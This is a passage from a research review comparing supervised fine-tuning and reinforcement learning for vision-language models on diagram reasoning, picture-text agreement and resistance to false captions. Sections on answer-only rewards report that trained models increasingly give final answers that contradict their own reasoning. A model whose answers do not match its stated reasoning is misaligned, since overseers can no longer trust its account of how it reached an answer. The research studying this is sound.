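| Regular | 33.3 | 1.4 | 23.6 | 61.1 | 31.9 |
| Irregular | 56.9 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 47.9 | 12.3 |
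| 3D | 65.3 | 43.1 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 79.2 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| Trapfield | 38.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 90.3 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that RL makes the model less dependent on texture, and support this in their main text with the results for regular and 3D mazes. The other three rows don't fit that conclusion. On irregular mazes, the SFT version did better with both new textures. On Trapfield, RL raised the score on the familiar texture from 38.9% to 90.3%, but the RL version scored 0% on the new textures, while the SFT version scored 9.7% on one of them. The RL version's rate of reaching the goal by any route fell from 100% to 1.4%. This RL result is a much clearer case of overfitting to familiar pictures than the SFT result on red cards.

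Even on regular mazes, the RL model lost almost half of its accuracy when the texture changed. On the second new texture, its accuracy fell by 29.2 points, compared with 9.7 for the SFT version. The RL model was still more accurate than the SFT version, but RL did not make it less sensitive to texture here.

The table in the appendix also seems to contain errors. RL's results on the two new textures are identical for all five maze types and all four measures. SFT's results differ between the textures, so one set of RL results is probably a copy of the other. Judging by the paper's main results, the untrained model's scores on the familiar texture are in the wrong rows for three maze types. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether they used the same mazes for each texture. Their results are a useful counterexample to a general claim about RL, but are too uncertain for finer comparisons.

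### The same scenes from another camera

*Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing different renderings of a single problem. In one of its tasks, the model is given pictures of a scene of simple 3D objects before and after a series of changes, and has to list the changes, such as a new colour for one object or a new position for another. All training pictures show the scene from the front. The test uses 6,000 new scenes, with the final state of each rendered from the front, the left and the right. The objects and the correct list of changes are the same for all three views.

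They trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, on the same 60,000 problems in four ways. The first used SFT on answers only, the second used SFT on worked solutions, the third used only RL, with GRPO, and the fourth used a short stage of SFT on 1,600 worked solutions before RL. The table gives accuracy in percent from the paper's March 2025 version. "Side" is the average for the left and right views, which differ by at most 1.1 points for the trained models.

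| Training | 7B, front | 7B, side | 2B, front | 2B, side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 12.8 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT on answers | 82.2 | 54.6 | 77.4 | 49.8 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 81.3 | 47.9 | 64.4 | 43.0 |
| RL only | 67.7 | 56.7 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Short SFT, then RL | 80.0 | 59.0 | 74.6 | 64.1 |

Unlike on red cards, SFT did not make the models worse on the unfamiliar views, and it raised the larger model's score from 12.8% to 54.6%. The backbone could barely do this task from any angle, so it had little accuracy to lose.

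The models trained with RL lost less when the camera moved. The larger model lost 11.0 points after RL alone and 21.0 after short SFT followed by RL, compared with 27.6 and 33.5 after the two kinds of SFT. But the models trained with RL alone also learned less from the front view. Their side-view answer accuracy was only two points higher than with SFT in the larger model, and 16 points lower in the smaller one. Short SFT followed by RL gave the best side-view accuracy in both sizes, the result that best supports Chu and colleagues.

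The design of the reward mattered as much as the choice between SFT and RL. The figures in the table come from a reward that counts only fully correct changes. Tan and colleagues also tested two other rewards with the same training method, short SFT followed by RL. When they gave partial credit for partly correct changes, the larger model's front-view accuracy rose slightly to 80.9%, but its side-view accuracy fell from 59.0% to 52.9%, lower than with SFT on answers alone. When they subtracted points for partly correct changes instead, side-view accuracy rose to 64.0%, 11 points higher than with partial credit.

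These scores also set a lower limit on inconsistency. After SFT on worked solutions, the larger model scores 33 points lower on average from the left than from the front, so the average difference between its scores on the two views of a problem must be at least 33 points. For RL alone, the minimum is 10 points. The true differences could be much larger, but Tan and colleagues don't report how often the answers to the two views matched.

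The side view may also be harder in itself. The picture of the scene before the changes is always taken from the front, so the model has to match objects across two camera positions. A relabelled triangle requires no such step. Some of the loss may therefore occur because the training never covered matching across views, rather than because the model depends on how the pictures look.

In a separate counting task, Tan and colleagues trained models on scenes of plain blocks and tested them on scenes with other kinds of objects. On question types seen in training, SFT on answers lowered the larger model's accuracy from 54.5% to 42.5%, while RL raised it to 63.6%. In the smaller model, SFT raised accuracy from 42.7% to 51.1% and RL raised it to 58.0%. RL therefore outperformed SFT at both sizes, but SFT reduced accuracy only in the larger model. Because the test scenes were new, this task, like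 the one with routes in new cities, measures transfer rather than agreement across renderings of the same problem.

### The missing experiment

Only the moved-camera test clearly keeps each problem and its answer fixed while changing the picture. The red-card test changes a single irrelevant feature, but it uses newly dealt hands. None of the three papers directly measures how often a model's answers agree across renderings of the same problem.

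A direct test would start from one backbone and one set of training problems, each with a single drawing. Researchers would train one copy of the backbone on worked solutions to these problems and another on the problems with RL, saving checkpoints throughout both runs. They would test every checkpoint on new problems, each drawn in the training style and redrawn in several versions, and record which pairs of answers agree and whether the matching answers are right. The MathLens program could produce the drawings.

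Consistency tends to rise with accuracy, so the useful comparison is between an SFT checkpoint and an RL checkpoint with equal accuracy on the familiar drawings. If the RL checkpoint's answers still agreed with each other more often on the redrawn versions, better problem solving alone could not explain the difference. Repeated runs on identical pictures would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise, and several training runs per method would show whether the difference holds across random seeds. Reward design would need a separate comparison because it changed the results for side views so much.

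Part of this would require no new training, because Tan and colleagues already have four trained versions of each model and three views of each of 6,000 scenes. Comparing the answers across the three views would give the first consistency rates for SFT and RL with the same backbone and the same problems.

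## Where reinforcement learning does not make answers more consistent

On MathLens, RL raised agreement across diagrams in every model family tested. Three studies from 2026 test other properties that could also be called consistency, and the results for RL are mixed. The table shows the four studies separately.

| Property | What stays the same | What the test compares |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement across pictures | Question and facts | Answers to different drawings |
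| Agreement between picture and text | Question and facts | Answers from an image and from a description |
| Resistance to misleading text | Question and image | Answers with and without a false statement |
| Agreement between reasoning and answer | The whole input | The conclusion of the written reasoning and the final answer below it |

### An image and its description

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, give a model each math problem twice. One version has the original image. The other has a description of that image in words, together with a black image of the same size. The model scores on a problem only if it gets both versions right:

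$$M_{\text{v2r}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(i_n,p_n)=y_n \ \text{and}\ f(b_n,d_n,p_n)=y_n\big].$$

Here f is the model's answer, i the image, b the black image, d the description, p the question and y the correct answer. This is all-forms success with two forms.

The second measure, for vision, is the share of general image questions that the model answers correctly with the real image but not with a black one. The third, for reasoning, is accuracy on text-only math problems. The table gives all three measures, in percent, for three model families that had SFT before RL.

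| Family | Measure | Backbone | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | Image and description | 46 | 55 | 61 |
| | Vision | 38 | 47 | 42 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 78 | 78 |
| MMR1 | Image and description | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| | Vision | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 60 | 62 |
| Revisual-R1 | Image and description | 46 | 56 | 59 |
| | Vision | 38 | 40 | 35 |
| | Reasoning | 63 | 81 | 88 |

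Vision scores fell by five points during RL in two of the three families. MMR1's reasoning score fell during SFT and did not fully recover. Average accuracy on four visual reasoning benchmarks rose at every stage in all three families, so it did not show these declines. In its key findings, the paper lists the image-and-description score among the abilities that don't improve steadily, but in this table that score never falls and stays flat at only one step.

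RL raised the score that requires a correct answer from both the image and the description. That is weak evidence of better agreement, because the score also rises when a model gets better at math. Li, Li and Zhou don't report accuracy on each version separately. OpenMMReasoner's 61% could mean that it solves the same 61% of problems from either version. It could also mean that it solves 80% from the image and 80% from the description, in which case it would solve 38% of the problems in only one version.

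The scores are also noisy. They are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 questions per measure. If so, Revisual-R1 gained a net three questions during RL, and even if it lost none, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.25. MMR1's net gain of eight would be significant if it lost none, but not if it gained 14 and lost six.

The drops in vision scores may not mean that the models see less well. The measure removes every question that a model also answers correctly when shown a black image instead, so a model that gets better at guessing will score lower even if it reads images as well as before.

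Li, Li and Zhou also conclude that RL has its effect in the network's middle and late layers. In those layers, RL models give more weight to the visual tokens while they write their reasoning. Copying these layers from each RL model into its SFT checkpoint raised the image-and-description score by 4, 5 and 3 points. But copying the early and middle layers instead raised it by 8, 4 and 2 points, so these gains don't show that the late layers matter more than the early ones.

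They then repeated the RL stage for OpenMMReasoner with a third of the layers frozen, and write that freezing the late third eliminates the gains. Their numbers don't support that. The image-and-description score was 21 before RL, 29 after ordinary RL and 27 after RL with the late layers frozen, so the frozen run kept six of the eight points. (The same SFT checkpoint scores 55 in the table above, so the two experiments must have used different settings.)

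### A false caption and an unchanged image

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests models by adding misleading text while leaving the image unchanged. If the question is how many chairs are in a photograph, the researchers may put a false caption before it, such as "This is an image with five chairs." Or they may write the start of the model's reasoning, including the false claim that the image shows five chairs, and let the model continue from there. For most questions, a program picks the false claim at random from the wrong answer options.

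They tested five open models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained with RL, using five sets of questions about counting and spatial relations. Both kinds of text lowered accuracy substantially, though the paper gives these results only as plots. The neutral caption "This is an image." made almost no difference, and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the effect depended on what the text claimed rather than on its presence.

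A disclaimer that the caption might be wrong recovered some of the accuracy lost to a false caption, but also removed some of the accuracy gained from a correct one. If the model were checking the caption against the image, the disclaimer should not lower its accuracy when the caption is correct.

The paper gives exact figures for a different task, in which the model draws a box around an object described in the prompt. The score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The misleading text places an object on the wrong side of the image. The table shows how much the average score fell, with the fall as a share of the original score in brackets.

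| Model | False caption | False start to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 0.049 (6%) | – |
| VLAA-Thinker | 0.045 (6%) | 0.173 (22%) |
| Vision-R1 | 0.065 (13%) | 0.056 (11%) |
| Video-R1 | 0.232 (52%) | 0.087 (19%) |
| SpaceR | 0.268 (39%) | 0.548 (80%) |

None of the four trained models resisted a false caption clearly better than the backbone, and Video-R1 and SpaceR were far worse. Video-R1 moved its box in the false direction in 70% of cases, compared with 34% for the backbone. If the target was a girl on the left and the caption mentioned an object on the right, Video-R1 might draw a box over much of the right half of the picture.

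We can't tell from these results whether RL caused the damage, because each team trained its model differently and Zhao, Shah and colleagues didn't test the intermediate checkpoints. Further training can also help. InternVL3-8B lost 20% of its score when given a false caption, while SenseNova-SI, a version of it fine-tuned for spatial reasoning, lost 2%.

The five open models don't show a trade of stability for accuracy either, because training didn't make them more accurate on these questions. The backbone averages 72.4% over the five question sets without misleading text, and the trained models average between 68.7% and 72.3%.

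### Open and closed models

Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) lost less accuracy than the open ones, and their written reasoning matched their answers more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate and the most robust. Zhao, Shah and colleagues take the gap as a sign that current open RL training falls short, since the tasks are clearly manageable. That is possible, but the developers of the closed models haven't disclosed their training methods, and size or earlier training could explain the gap just as well.

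The tests also differed slightly between the two groups. Outsiders cannot write the start of a closed model's reasoning, so the researchers instructed the closed models to begin with the false text. They also excluded closed-model responses that gave no answer, which may make those models' results look slightly better.

Some failures occurred even though the model read the image correctly. Given a picture of four bananas captioned as showing none, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four in its written reasoning, but treated the caption as the premise of a logic puzzle and answered zero. Given a picture of one cat and its reflection, captioned as showing two cats, it went by the image and answered one. A false statement in the prompt makes it somewhat unclear what the user wants, and a person might hesitate too. However, adding an "I'm not sure" option mostly lowered the open models' accuracy, so being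 forced to choose doesn't seem to be the main problem.

### Accuracy and faithful reasoning during RL

Zhao, Shah and colleagues also ran RL themselves, which gives better evidence about its effect. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. A second set of runs added 2,100 geometry problems. In a third set, which also included the geometry problems, 40% of the counting and spatial questions came with a caption or the start of the reasoning. Half of these additions were true and half were false, so that the model couldn't learn simply to distrust all such text.

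Accuracy rose during training, even on prompts with misleading text, but false captions still caused a large drop when the model was trained without the added text. A model can improve on both kinds of prompt and remain just as easy to mislead. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80% on ordinary prompts and from 50% to 60% with false captions, the gap is still 20 points. Training with the added text nearly closed the gap for false captions but helped less with false reasoning.

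Meanwhile, the written reasoning became less faithful, even on ordinary prompts and even in the runs with added text. "Faithful" here means only that the final answer matches the reasoning's conclusion. The study doesn't address the harder question of whether the reasoning actually produced the answer.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the two matched. On 600 responses that people also judged, it agreed with the majority of human judges 91.8% of the time. It found a mismatch in 34.7% of these responses and people found one in 29.2%, so the reported levels of unfaithfulness are probably a little high. The large variation between random seeds is a bigger worry, because it sometimes exceeded the differences between the training sets.

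In one case, the researchers started SpaceR's reasoning with the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the image. The model's reasoning went on to conclude that the apples were at the top, but its final answer was "bottom right", which was correct.

The false-reasoning test makes such mismatches likely. Ideally, a model rejects the false opening in its reasoning and then answers correctly. If it doesn't, it either follows the false reasoning to a wrong answer or contradicts it to give a right one. The open models that resisted the false openings best also had the most mismatches. They had the most on ordinary prompts too, so the test alone doesn't explain the mismatches.

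The researchers tried a reward that counted a correct answer only if the reasoning agreed with it, which kept the reasoning and the answer aligned. But when they combined this reward with the added captions and openings, training became unstable, and the model tended to learn to follow the true captions because that was the easiest way to get the full reward.

### Answers that contradict the reasoning

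Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) measured the same problem in *Prioritizing the Best*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on ViRL, a collection of image problems, rewarding only the final answer. They tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The results are in percent.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.0 | 53.6 |
| Answer contradicts the reasoning | 5.0 | 19.2 |
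| Correct, but contradicts the reasoning | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Correct and consistent with the reasoning | 47.3 | 47.4 |

Accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but almost all of that gain came from correct answers that the model's reasoning didn't support. The share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 training steps. Contradictions between the reasoning and the answer were still at 6% after 60 steps but reached 19% by step 140, so a shorter run would have kept much of the benefit.

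An answer-only reward can directly encourage contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer. In one example, the reasoning arrives at x = −11 but the final answer is 10, which would still earn the full reward if 10 is the reference answer. GRPO would then make every token of that response more probable, including the unexplained switch at the end. On multiple-choice questions, the model often worked out one result and chose a different option, sometimes the nearest one. But guessing among options can't be the only cause, because contradictions also rose from 1.8% to 14.7% on questions without options.

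In a separate comparison, Jia and colleagues trained one copy of a model on image problems and another on GSM8K, a set of text-only arithmetic problems. They tested both copies on the same image benchmarks.

| | Start | RL on text | RL on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.1 | 52.0 | 52.9 |
| Answer contradicts the reasoning | 5.0 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Correct and consistent with the reasoning | 47.2 | 50.7 | 49.9 |

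Training on text made contradictions rarer, but training on images made them more common. This may be because RL regularly rewarded contradictory responses in the image run. Of 500 responses inspected in the training logs at each checkpoint, between 2.4% and 5.6% in the image run contradicted themselves and still scored above 0.5, compared with at most 0.2% in the text run.

This doesn't prove that images are the cause, because the two datasets also differ in subject matter and in how a program checks the answers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't a clean test of text against images. They don't explain why contradictions reached 8.2% in this image run but 19.2% in the main one. The effect has the same direction in both runs, but its size clearly depends on something other than the presence of images.

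RL can avoid this increase. In another run on the same image problems, a language model ranked the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning, and higher-ranked responses earned larger rewards. If one of four correct responses ranked best, two tied and one ranked worst, their rewards would be 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while a wrong response would get 0. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, and only 1.2% of answers were correct but contradictory. But the ranking model doesn't receive the image, so it can reward coherent reasoning that starts from a misread label.

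### One kind of agreement without another

In the triangle problem, a model can have some of these properties without the others. If a model misreads the 24 the same way in every drawing, its answers agree across pictures and follow from its reasoning, but it would answer differently if given the facts as text. If a model has memorized 4√21, its answers agree across pictures and between picture and text, but they may contradict its reasoning. Either model might also change its answer if given a caption with the false value CD = 20, and only a test with false text would reveal this.

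Some trained models also became more consistent on one measure without improving on another. During RL, Revisual-R1 became more consistent across the MathLens diagrams, while its score on the black-image test of vision fell. Vision-R1 was also more consistent across diagrams than its backbone, but it was no better at ignoring a false caption when drawing boxes. These comparisons combine different tasks and test sets because nobody has yet measured all four properties on the same checkpoints.

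## Whether the method or the data makes the difference

Most comparisons between SFT and RL change both the loss and the text the model learns from. In the card game, for example, the SFT copy learned from ready-made solutions, while the RL copy learned from its own attempts. RL's advantage on new pictures could come from either difference.

Several studies try to separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, and most attribute SFT's shortcomings to its training examples. Of the five discussed here, three used only text, and none measured agreement across renderings. Applying their findings to redrawn diagrams is therefore partly guesswork.

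### Few tokens record what the model saw

Chu and colleagues suspect that the copy of the model they trained with SFT overfitted to the reasoning in the example answers and neglected the tokens that name the cards, because the answers contain far more reasoning tokens.

Suppose an example answer has 100 tokens, and four of them name the cards. A loss averaged over tokens gives those four 4% of the weight. Now suppose the model gives each card token a probability of 0.5 and each of the other 96 tokens a probability of 0.9. Perfect card reading would lower the average loss by 0.028. Raising the probability of each of the other tokens from 0.90 to 0.93 would lower it by 0.031, so slightly improving the wording of the reasoning lowers the loss more than learning to read the cards perfectly. SFT still trains card reading, because the model is worse at predicting the four card tokens and they therefore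 make up about 22% of the loss before either improvement.

Rewarding the whole answer makes card reading much more important. A model that reads each card correctly 90% of the time reads all four correctly only 66% of the time. In the other 34%, the formula will almost always fail, however good the arithmetic is. RL then lowers the probability of every token in the failed answer, not just the misread card, but over many attempts correct readings appear more often in successful answers than in failed ones.

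In the triangle problem, one or two tokens determine whether 24 is the length of AD or AC. SFT could teach a model the wording of the derivation but leave it bad at reading labels, and it may then misread different labels in different drawings. This would fit the finding that R1-Onevision and Vision-R1 became worse at reading length labels after SFT on image problems.

The token-count explanation fits the effect of SFT on text-only problems less well. Those solutions contain no tokens that record a picture, but both models trained on them became much better at reading angle labels, although slightly worse at reading lengths. Chu and colleagues offer the explanation only as a hypothesis and leave it to future work. One test would be to multiply the loss on the four card tokens by 24, so that together they count as much as the other 96. If card recognition still got worse during SFT, the number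 of tokens would not be the reason.

### Examples that the model cannot solve

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of RL's advantage to a filter built into GRPO, which skips problems that the model always or never solves. SFT has no such filter, so it also trains the model on examples far beyond its ability.

They tested this with images, using Qwen2.5-VL in two sizes. After a short first stage of SFT on 400 examples, the model answered every training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT separately on the easy, medium and hard examples, using the same number of each.

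In the first task, the model names the object in a photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The new pictures come from ImageNet-R, which has drawings and other artistic versions of the objects, and ImageNet-A, which has unusually difficult photographs. In the second task, the model draws a box around an object described in words. The test sets Ref-L4 and Lisa contain descriptions and pictures unlike those in training. The table gives accuracy in percent for the seven-billion-parameter model.

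| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Ref-L4 | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| SFT on easy, 100 steps | 79.2 | 59.4 | 42.2 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| SFT on medium, 100 steps | 85.5 | 58.7 | 42.5 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SFT on hard, 100 steps | 85.3 | 43.3 | 34.9 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| SFT on everything, 600 steps | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 |
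| GRPO on everything, 600 steps | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| SFT on medium, 600 steps | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 73.2 | 70.1 |
| SFT on easy and medium, 600 steps | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 |

Training on hard examples improved accuracy on ordinary photographs as much as training on medium ones did, but it lowered accuracy on artistic versions by 14 points. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full training set, but even a 5% share lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points compared with SFT on easy and medium examples alone. Lu and colleagues also found that hard examples produce larger gradients, so each one changes the model more.

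SFT without the hard examples averages 61.1% over the four tests with new pictures, compared with 59.5% for GRPO and 57.6% for ordinary SFT. (The paper gives the first figure as 62.1%, but its results for the four tests average 61.1%.) The advantage over GRPO comes mainly from ImageNet-R, and GRPO is still better on Lisa. GRPO ended almost six points below the starting model on ImageNet-R, so RL generalized better than ordinary SFT there only in the sense that its score fell less.

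These results also suggest that token counts are not the whole explanation. Ordinary SFT made the model worse on artistic versions even in the first task, where the answer is a single word and there is no long reasoning to outweigh the part about the picture.

A hard example could harm consistency in a similar way. If a model can't read a diagram well enough to derive the solution, it can still lower the SFT loss by associating the solution with incidental features of the drawing, and a redrawn version may lack those features. Lu and colleagues didn't test this directly, because a painting of one dog and a photograph of another are not two renderings of the same problem. The MathLens result also fits this explanation poorly, since Vision-R1's SFT examples were probably easy and training on them still lowered its consistency.

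The filter in this experiment is cruder than the one in GRPO. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of producing eight wrong answers in eight attempts. As a result, many problems labelled hard are ones the model can occasionally solve. SFT excludes them permanently, while GRPO can start learning from them as the model improves.

Lu and colleagues also tried the filter on 6,400 school problems with worked solutions generated by a larger model. On six benchmarks of published problems, SFT on medium examples averaged 55.3%, ordinary SFT 53.9% and GRPO 53.1%. Even ordinary SFT scored slightly higher than RL. The benchmarks contain no redrawn diagrams, so a model that had overfitted to familiar ones could still have done well.

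### Examples that all look the same

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute SFT's poor generalization to the fixed instructions in its training data. They used text-only versions of the card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the Sokoban training examples, the moves are always called up, down, left and right, but the test prompts rename them, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

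After SFT on bare answers, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the familiar names and none with new ones. When Lin and colleagues kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, its success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but ignored the instruction about names, because that part of the prompt had never changed during training.

They then used four random words as the names of the moves in every training example and stated what the words meant in the prompt. In another version of the data, the answers included worked reasoning. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

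| Training | Familiar names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, answers with varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, worked reasoning with varied names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 40 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 10 |

Training on varied names almost eliminated the failures on new names, without any change to the SFT loss function. The effect on harder puzzles depended on whether the training answers included worked reasoning. On the larger grid with two boxes, varied names lowered success from 19% to 9% with bare answers but raised it from 28% to 40% with worked reasoning. In the card game, varied rules and worked reasoning together raised success under a new rule (jack, queen and king all count as 5) from 23% to 93%,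 compared with 80% for RL.

The comparison with RL is less convincing than the comparison between kinds of SFT. With Llama-3.1-8B, the RL run solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles, so it was a weak baseline. The worked reasoning also came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task. They showed that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but not that RL is unnecessary.

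The visual equivalent would be to train on many renderings of each problem instead of one. Lin and colleagues used no images, so the benefit for diagrams is a hypothesis. Varied renderings would also have to teach a model to disregard a change, whereas varied instructions teach it to respond to one. A new name for "up" changes the correct answer, and the model fails because it ignores the new name. When a diagram is rotated, the correct answer stays the same, but the model fails because it responds to the rotation.

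New letters on a diagram are the closest match to the Sokoban test, because the model must use the letters it is given. The most useful clue for the other changes is that training on varied names helped only with new names when the model learned from bare answers, but also helped with larger puzzles when it learned from worked reasoning. Training on rotated diagrams may likewise help with rotation. Whether it would also help with extra lines, which lowered accuracy on MathLens much more than rotation did, could depend on whether the training data includes worked solutions.

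### Where the solutions come from and how many there are

RL also usually trains on far more solutions than SFT. With eight attempts per problem, it uses eight solutions where a typical SFT set has one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, a text-only study, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave both methods the same number of solutions per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 math problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, such as science questions and planning.

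The SFT solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the backbone itself after RL. The table gives the average score on the twelve benchmarks. "Best mixture" is the best of several proportions of the two kinds of solution.

| Training | At most one solution per problem | As many solutions as RL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| SFT, solutions from the RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
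| SFT, best mixture | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The backbone scored 33.8 and the RL-trained model 43.8. SFT looks much worse than RL when it uses one solution per problem. It reaches the same level with about 138,000 solutions, but only if most of them come from the RL-trained model. SFT on solutions from the other, stronger model barely improved on the backbone, even with the larger number of solutions.

The best mixture's lead of 0.6 points over RL is too small to show that SFT generalizes better. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, which reflects only the choice of test questions. Hou and colleagues didn't repeat the training with other random seeds, and picking the best of several mixtures also favours SFT. On a second backbone, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

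About 71% of the solutions in the larger set have wrong final answers. Adding them to the correct ones still improved the scores, perhaps because they contain many correct steps. The improvement may not carry over to problems with diagrams, because a wrong solution to a geometry problem often starts from a misread label, and SFT on that solution would train the model to repeat the misreading.

Hou and colleagues suggest that training on more solutions helps because they include more of the uncommon methods. A language model labelled the methods in the training solutions and found 138, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more solutions used the uncommon methods more often on the new benchmarks and solved more questions with them.

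The researchers also prove a related result for a simplified one-layer model. Each question contains K cues, and each cue leads to its own correct answer. RL learns to use all the cues about equally, while SFT learns mainly the cue that the example solutions use most. When a test question contains only one cue, SFT does almost as well as RL if at least 1/log K of the example solutions used that cue, but SFT succeeds at most half the time if no more than 1/K of them did.

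This theory plausibly applies to diagrams too. A textbook diagram may offer several cues to which segment has length 24, such as the label's position and the proportions of the lines. A model that has learned to rely on one cue will fail on a redrawn version that lacks it. But the proof assumes that the model already connects every cue to the right answer, and vision-language models often don't.

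### Stopping too early and starting too small

The results also depend on when in training a model is tested. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained text-only models on 20,480 math problems with long worked solutions and tested them throughout training. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B was much better at mathematics, had gained little on some code and science tests, and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the backbone on all of these. Many scores fell before recovering, so testing a checkpoint from the low point would make SFT look worse than it is.

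Answers were longest when performance was weakest and became shorter as it recovered. Vision-R1's SFT checkpoint, which showed overthinking and low consistency, may have been at such a low point, although its training solutions were much shorter than those in this study. Chu and colleagues' SFT runs are harder to explain this way because their performance declined as training continued. Ren and colleagues point out that those runs had no long worked reasoning.

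The quality of the training solutions also made a large difference. The backbone scored 44.1% on a graduate-level science test. Training on long worked solutions raised the score to 63.3%, while training on the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning raised it to only 48.3%. Training on human-written solutions to the same problems, which were often short and skipped steps, lowered it to 38.4%. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the score from 44.1% to 53.0%, which suggests that habits such as checking and backtracking can carry over from a narrow task.

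Smaller models benefited less. The 1.7-billion-parameter version improved only marginally or got worse on every benchmark, and it kept writing long answers. This suggests that, when reading diagrams, a small model may copy the style of careful checking without rereading the labels.

Ren and colleagues also compared two schedules with the same number of training steps and the same batch size. Eight passes over about 2,560 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, and one pass over all 20,480 gave 46.8%. Hou and colleagues found that repeating fewer solutions was worse than training once on many different ones, but they changed only the number of distinct solutions. Their model trained on each problem about eight times in either case. Despite their apparent conflict, both results are compatible with the idea that a model should train on each problem several times, preferably with a different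 solution each time.

In a separate comparison that used the same problems, batch size and number of updates for both methods, SFT beat GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks, but results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because they didn't match the total compute and GRPO depends heavily on the design of its reward.

### How much the method still matters

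These studies suggest that SFT's loss function alone does not explain why accuracy falls on new inputs, since training with the same loss function can raise or lower that accuracy depending on the examples. Image and text examples had opposite effects on MathLens, which also suggests that the choice of examples matters.

The case for data gives weaker support to the claim that RL is unnecessary. In Hou and colleagues' study, the SFT runs that matched RL used solutions from an RL-trained model, and Lin and colleagues' worked reasoning also came from one. RL produces solutions that suit the model being trained, concentrates on problems within that model's reach and supplies many attempts at each. These properties of the data result from the method. Lu and colleagues come closest to avoiding this dependence on RL, since their filter needs only answers sampled from the model before RL.

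Some effects of the training method also remain when the problems are the same. For example, changing only the reward made a large difference to side-view accuracy in Tan and colleagues' moved-camera test.

The explanations imply different results for SFT on many renderings of each problem. The predictions below are inferences from the studies, which didn't include this experiment.

| Explanation | Evidence | Expected effect of many renderings |
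|---|---|---|
| Few tokens record the picture | Images; untested hypothesis | Small gain, because those tokens keep the same share of the loss |
| Some examples are too hard | Images | Gain if researchers remove renderings the model never solves |
| Examples all look the same | Text | Large gain for the kinds of change in training; gain for others less certain |
| Too few solutions, or an unsuitable source | Text | Gain if each rendering has its own solution from a similar model |
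| Training too short, or model too small | Text | Possible early drop, then a gain in larger models |

Researchers could test the third explanation by running the controlled comparison of SFT and RL proposed earlier twice, first with one drawing per problem and then with eight. If uniform examples are the main cause, eight drawings should close most of the gap in consistency between SFT and RL. If both methods improve equally, something else is the main cause of the gap.

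The SFT copy with eight drawings should also have a different worked solution for each drawing. Otherwise, it could memorize one solution for all eight without learning to read the labels.

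## Training models to agree across renderings

Ordinary GRPO puts the answers to each picture in a separate group, so it never compares answers across renderings. Suppose the triangle problem is in the training set twice, once as drawn and once rotated, and the model answers each picture four times. It gets the original right every time and the rotated copy right twice. Only the answers to the rotated copy give a training signal, and the wrong ones get a reward of 0 for being incorrect, with no added penalty for disagreeing with the answers to the original. Some newer methods try to reward agreement more directly by linking the two groups.

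### How ConsistRoll works

Zou and colleagues published one such method, ConsistRoll, in June 2026. For each training problem, it works as follows:

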